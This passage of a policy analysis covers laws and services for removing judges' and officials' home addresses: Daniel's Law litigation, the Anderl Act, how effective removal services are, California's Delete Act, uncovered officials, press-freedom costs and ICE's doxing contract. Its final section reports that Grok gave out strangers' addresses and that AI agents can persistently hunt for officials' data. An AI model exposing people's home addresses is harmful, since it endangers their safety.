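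Atlas Data Privacy charges subscribers a fee, takes over their legal claims, sends removal notices, sues companies that don't comply and shares any damages with subscribers, according to the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025). A company that ignored notices from all of Atlas's roughly 19,000 subscribers would owe at least $19 million. Atlas has filed hundreds of lawsuits, according to a lawyer quoted in Klein Moynihan's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*. The defendants include people-search sites, mailing-list firms, the property site Zillow and websites that publish voter rolls.

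Several police and corrections officers are suing alongside Atlas. At least two of them allege that people who stalked or threatened them found their addresses through data brokers.

The companies argue that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and punishes companies that were not at fault. They concede that protecting officials is a compelling aim. All the federal trial judges in New Jersey, whom the law also protects, stepped aside, so a Pennsylvania judge heard the cases. In 2024 he upheld the law, predicting that New Jersey's courts would require proof of negligence.

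The Third Circuit was less sure, and in September 2025 it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court whether a company had to be at fault to be liable. It worried that companies with only ten business days to respond might delete more than the law requires, which would suppress lawful speech. But it noted that this risk may be small, because whether something is an official's home address is a clear, objective question.

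In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held on August 12 that a company can owe actual damages without any fault. Legislators had deleted the "reasonable person" wording and required wilful or reckless conduct only for punitive damages. The court acknowledged that a careful company could still miss the deadline, for instance if many requests arrived at once. It left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

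That answer weakened the law's defense, because the Third Circuit had suggested that liability without fault could be unconstitutional. First Amendment experts told Law360 that the ruling had probably doomed the law (*NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled on this question yet. In September 2026 it refused to pause evidence exchange in the lawsuits while it considers the challenge (Law360, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*).

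On October 27, 2026, another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down a similar law in West Virginia, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026). That law let officials sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. New Jersey's law has a better chance of surviving because it requires a warning, but neither law requires officials to prove that the company was at fault.

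Other rulings favour New Jersey. In April 2026 a federal court upheld Daniel's Law as applied to a Democratic fundraising company, although it accepted that the law regulated political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against Charles Kratovil, a journalist who had discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours' drive from the city. The ruling allowed the state to stop him from publishing the director's street address, though he could still name the town.

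More than a dozen states have similar laws, so a defeat for New Jersey could affect many officials. The Anderl Act looks safer on this point, because people owe damages under it only after knowingly disobeying a judge's order.

### What the federal courts have removed

The courts began helping judges remove their details from the web in March 2022, before the Anderl Act passed. About 1,000 of 2,300 eligible judges had enrolled by early 2023, according to SoCal Appellate (2023), a legal blog. Bloomberg Law's *New Judicial Security Program Helps Over 2,000 Judges, Relatives* (2025) reports that the programme served more than 1,700 judges, 114 retired judges and 235 family members in 2024. If the number of eligible judges had not changed much, roughly three quarters were taking part, though some may have used only the programme's other services.

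The main published measure of removals is the 3 million items that the courts' vendor had helped take down by 2023. That figure measures the vendor's work rather than how many judges became hard to find, which is what matters to someone who fears an unwanted visitor.

Fix the Court asked the U.S. Marshals Service how many removal requests judges had made and whether websites had complied within 72 hours. According to Fix the Court's *Document Dump* (2026), the Marshals replied that they kept no such records because the programme wasn't theirs. A later request asked how many judges had enrolled and how many items the programme had removed each year, but the Marshals' interim reply gave neither figure. The courts' Administrative Office would have this information, but the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the courts.

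The pizza deliveries are a discouraging sign for data removal. In fiscal 2025 the Marshals investigated more than 100 unsolicited deliveries to the homes of federal judges and their families, more than 20 of them in Daniel Anderl's name, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Capitol Hill Day 2026 Resource Materials* (2026). Strangers therefore still had judges' home addresses three years after the removal programme began. It is unclear how many of those judges had enrolled, or whether the senders had collected the addresses earlier.

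Government websites also expose officials' data. The FBA describes a public site that shows a judge's address and, with one more click, the floor plan of the house. The Anderl Act created grants to help states and counties hide such details, but Congress provided only $7.5 million in fiscal 2026, which the FBA expects to cover few applicants. The programme still hadn't opened for applications in July 2026, according to FBA (2026).

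### Do commercial removal services work?

Removal companies find a customer's listings on people-search sites and ask the sites to delete them. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven of these services on 28 volunteers. The volunteers started with 332 listings on 13 people-search sites, and 117 (35%) were gone after four months. Researchers also sent requests by hand for four other volunteers, which removed about 70% of their listings. Every volunteer still appeared on at least one site, though the sample was small.

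*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* reports that four services removed 48.2% of the records they had found, many of which were wrong.

The 28 volunteers averaged about 12 listings each. If each deletion request has an independent chance s of succeeding, the chance of clearing all 12 is:

s¹²

If a judge's address is listed on 12 sites and each removal independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance of removing every listing is 1.4%. If each removal has a 95% chance, it is 54%. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because failures tend to cluster on a few sites. But a removal service can delete most of the listings and still leave the address easy to find with a short search.

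Listings also come back, because brokers keep buying new copies of public records. No published test seems to reliably measure how often this happens, since that would take years of follow-up. DeleteMe, a removal company, says it took down 204,509 listings in 18 months for up to 500 staff and officials of Utah's courts. That is more than 400 per person, though some could be the same listing deleted repeatedly. The figure comes from the company's marketing and doesn't show what was still online.

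A court could have someone independent of its removal service search for the current addresses of 50 enrolled judges before the service starts, then again after three months and after a year. The share of judges whose addresses can still be found would be a much better basis for renewing the contract than the total number of deletions.

### Rules that cover every broker

General privacy laws protect officials without requiring them to identify themselves as officials. California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, goes furthest. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use one state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Since August, brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days, and a broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 a day.

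The repeated checks should help with listings that come back. Suppose 12 brokers each pick up an official's address again once a year, at random times, and delete it at the next check. Each listing would be online for about 22 days a year on average, but the address would be available from at least one broker for roughly half the year.

The larger weakness is that brokers don't have to delete information that comes from public records, such as voter rolls, and officials' addresses often come from those records. The platform also depends on brokers registering. In August 2026 California's privacy agency announced a settlement with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary details from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

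New Jersey's own data-broker law took effect in June 2026 and bans some sales of sensitive data. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators have postponed the registration requirement until spring. Political data firms also want changes, and one warned that the law would cost it millions (Greenwood, 2026, *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*).

There is no comparable federal rule. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying credit-reporting law to more data brokers. The proposal would also have restricted sales of names, addresses and other identifying details held by credit bureaus, which the Anderl Act does not count as data brokers. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership.

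### Officials without the right

Election workers are the largest group that these laws, including the Anderl Act and Daniel's Law, don't cover. The Brennan Center's mailing list alone had nearly four times as many local election officials as there were federal judges eligible for the courts' programme in 2023, and hundreds of thousands of people serve as poll workers in a national election. A few states, including California and Colorado, help election workers keep their addresses out of government records, but this doesn't include a right to make brokers delete the copies they already have.

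The Anderl Act also omits federal prosecutors, state judges and members of Congress. A state judge's rights depend on the state. After the murder of Judge Andrew Wilkinson, Maryland passed a law that gives recipients of a removal request 72 hours to comply, according to Troutman (2024). Rhode Island protects its own judges and federal judges who live there, according to National Law Review, but not its prosecutors or police.

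The first wave of laws, most of which followed an attack on a judge, did little for state legislators. After the Minnesota shootings, colleagues asked Vermont legislator Monique Priestley about widening protection, according to Privacy Daily's *Violence Against Minnesota Lawmakers Could Prompt State Regulation, Registry of Data Brokers* (2025). She had already delayed her own bill because she feared a weak version would pass.

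But each new group of officials covered by name creates another list of people whose addresses are sensitive. A one-day poll worker might also prefer not to tell a hundred data brokers that she works in elections. A general deletion right such as California's avoids both problems, so it is a better fit for election workers if legislators close the public-records gap.

### What the public loses

Property records let reporters check what officials own. In 2023 ProPublica used them to show that the Republican donor Harlan Crow had bought property from Justice Clarence Thomas, who had not disclosed the sale. Voter rolls help people check whether a candidate lives in the district and whether the election office keeps accurate lists.

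In *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that West Virginia's law, which had no exemption for news, could deter journalists from publishing information central to holding officials accountable. Fix the Court objected to the Anderl Act while it was still a bill, partly because it covered the name of a relative's employer, which can show that a judge has a conflict of interest (*The Judiciary Just Testified Before Congress*, 2022).

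*Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) defends these laws against the First Amendment criticism. The privacy group EPIC also urged the Third Circuit to uphold Daniel's Law (EPIC, 2025). The case for these laws is strongest when they restrict bulk sales, because a people-search site that lists every judge in the country is not investigating any of them.

Counties could reduce the loss by keeping complete records at the office, where reporters and title searchers could still consult them, and removing only the online search by owner's name. This would restore some of the practical obscurity that existed before counties put the files online, and would inconvenience a distant attacker more than a local reporter. It would not affect copies that brokers already hold.

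### Hiding immigration officers' identities

The judicial laws hide where officials live, while ICE's "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" is also meant to hide who its officers are. ZeroFox, the security firm behind the initiative, sells AI software for finding leaked data on social media and the dark web, according to Loftus. ICE's parent department signed the $15 million contract in July 2026, and the licences are for the intelligence office of ICE's investigative division.

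That division investigates people, so staff have some reason to ask whether the software will do more than find and remove home addresses. One ICE official told Loftus that it sounded "like inside surveillance". ZeroFox has identified and categorised people involved in political activism, including during the 2015 unrest in Baltimore and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Neither ZeroFox nor ICE responded to Loftus's questions, and there is no public evidence that ICE has used the software against whistleblowers.

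Software that finds a leaked staff list may also help identify who leaked it. ICE could ease this concern by publishing the contract's terms and barring investigators from using what the software finds about ICE employees, except in cases of threats.

The contract didn't prevent the October 2026 leak of Homeland Security staff records, which came two months after ICE announced the initiative. Removal services depend on a website owner agreeing to take data down or a court being able to force them to, and neither condition holds when activists publish stolen files abroad.

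### What removal does against AI

Removal should reduce what AI finds, because current models mostly get personal details by searching the web. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got nothing right without web access. Grok drew partly on data brokers' listings when it gave out strangers' addresses, so deleting those listings would have left it with less information to draw on.

An AI agent can also undo part of the benefit of removing data. A person may give up after a few empty people-search pages, but an agent can keep searching court files, old PDFs and campaign websites, none of which data brokers control, with almost no extra effort from its user. Deleting most copies of an official's data therefore protects less against an agent than against an impatient person.

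Deleting web pages doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. A developer can block some answers or retrain a model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so an address on hundreds of sites is at greater risk than one on a single deed. Removing copies now may therefore keep the address out of future models. If an official moves, the address in existing models becomes outdated. The official then gains most by keeping the new address out of public records from the start, for example by having a trust buy the house where state law allows it.

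No court appears to have decided whether officials can use these laws against an AI company. The Anderl Act covers details that someone posts or displays publicly online, so a private answer to one user may fall outside it. Daniel's Law is broader, because its definition of "disclose" includes providing an address and even making it available in a database that nobody searches. If a developer received a notice and its chatbot still gave out the address after the deadline, the developer might owe $1,000, even if it had tried to comply.

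Complying would also be awkward, because a developer would need some way to recognise an address in order to block it, which could mean keeping a list of protected officials and their homes. A hacker who stole that list would have the information the law was meant to hide, unless the developer stored the addresses in a scrambled form that allows matching but is hard to read back.
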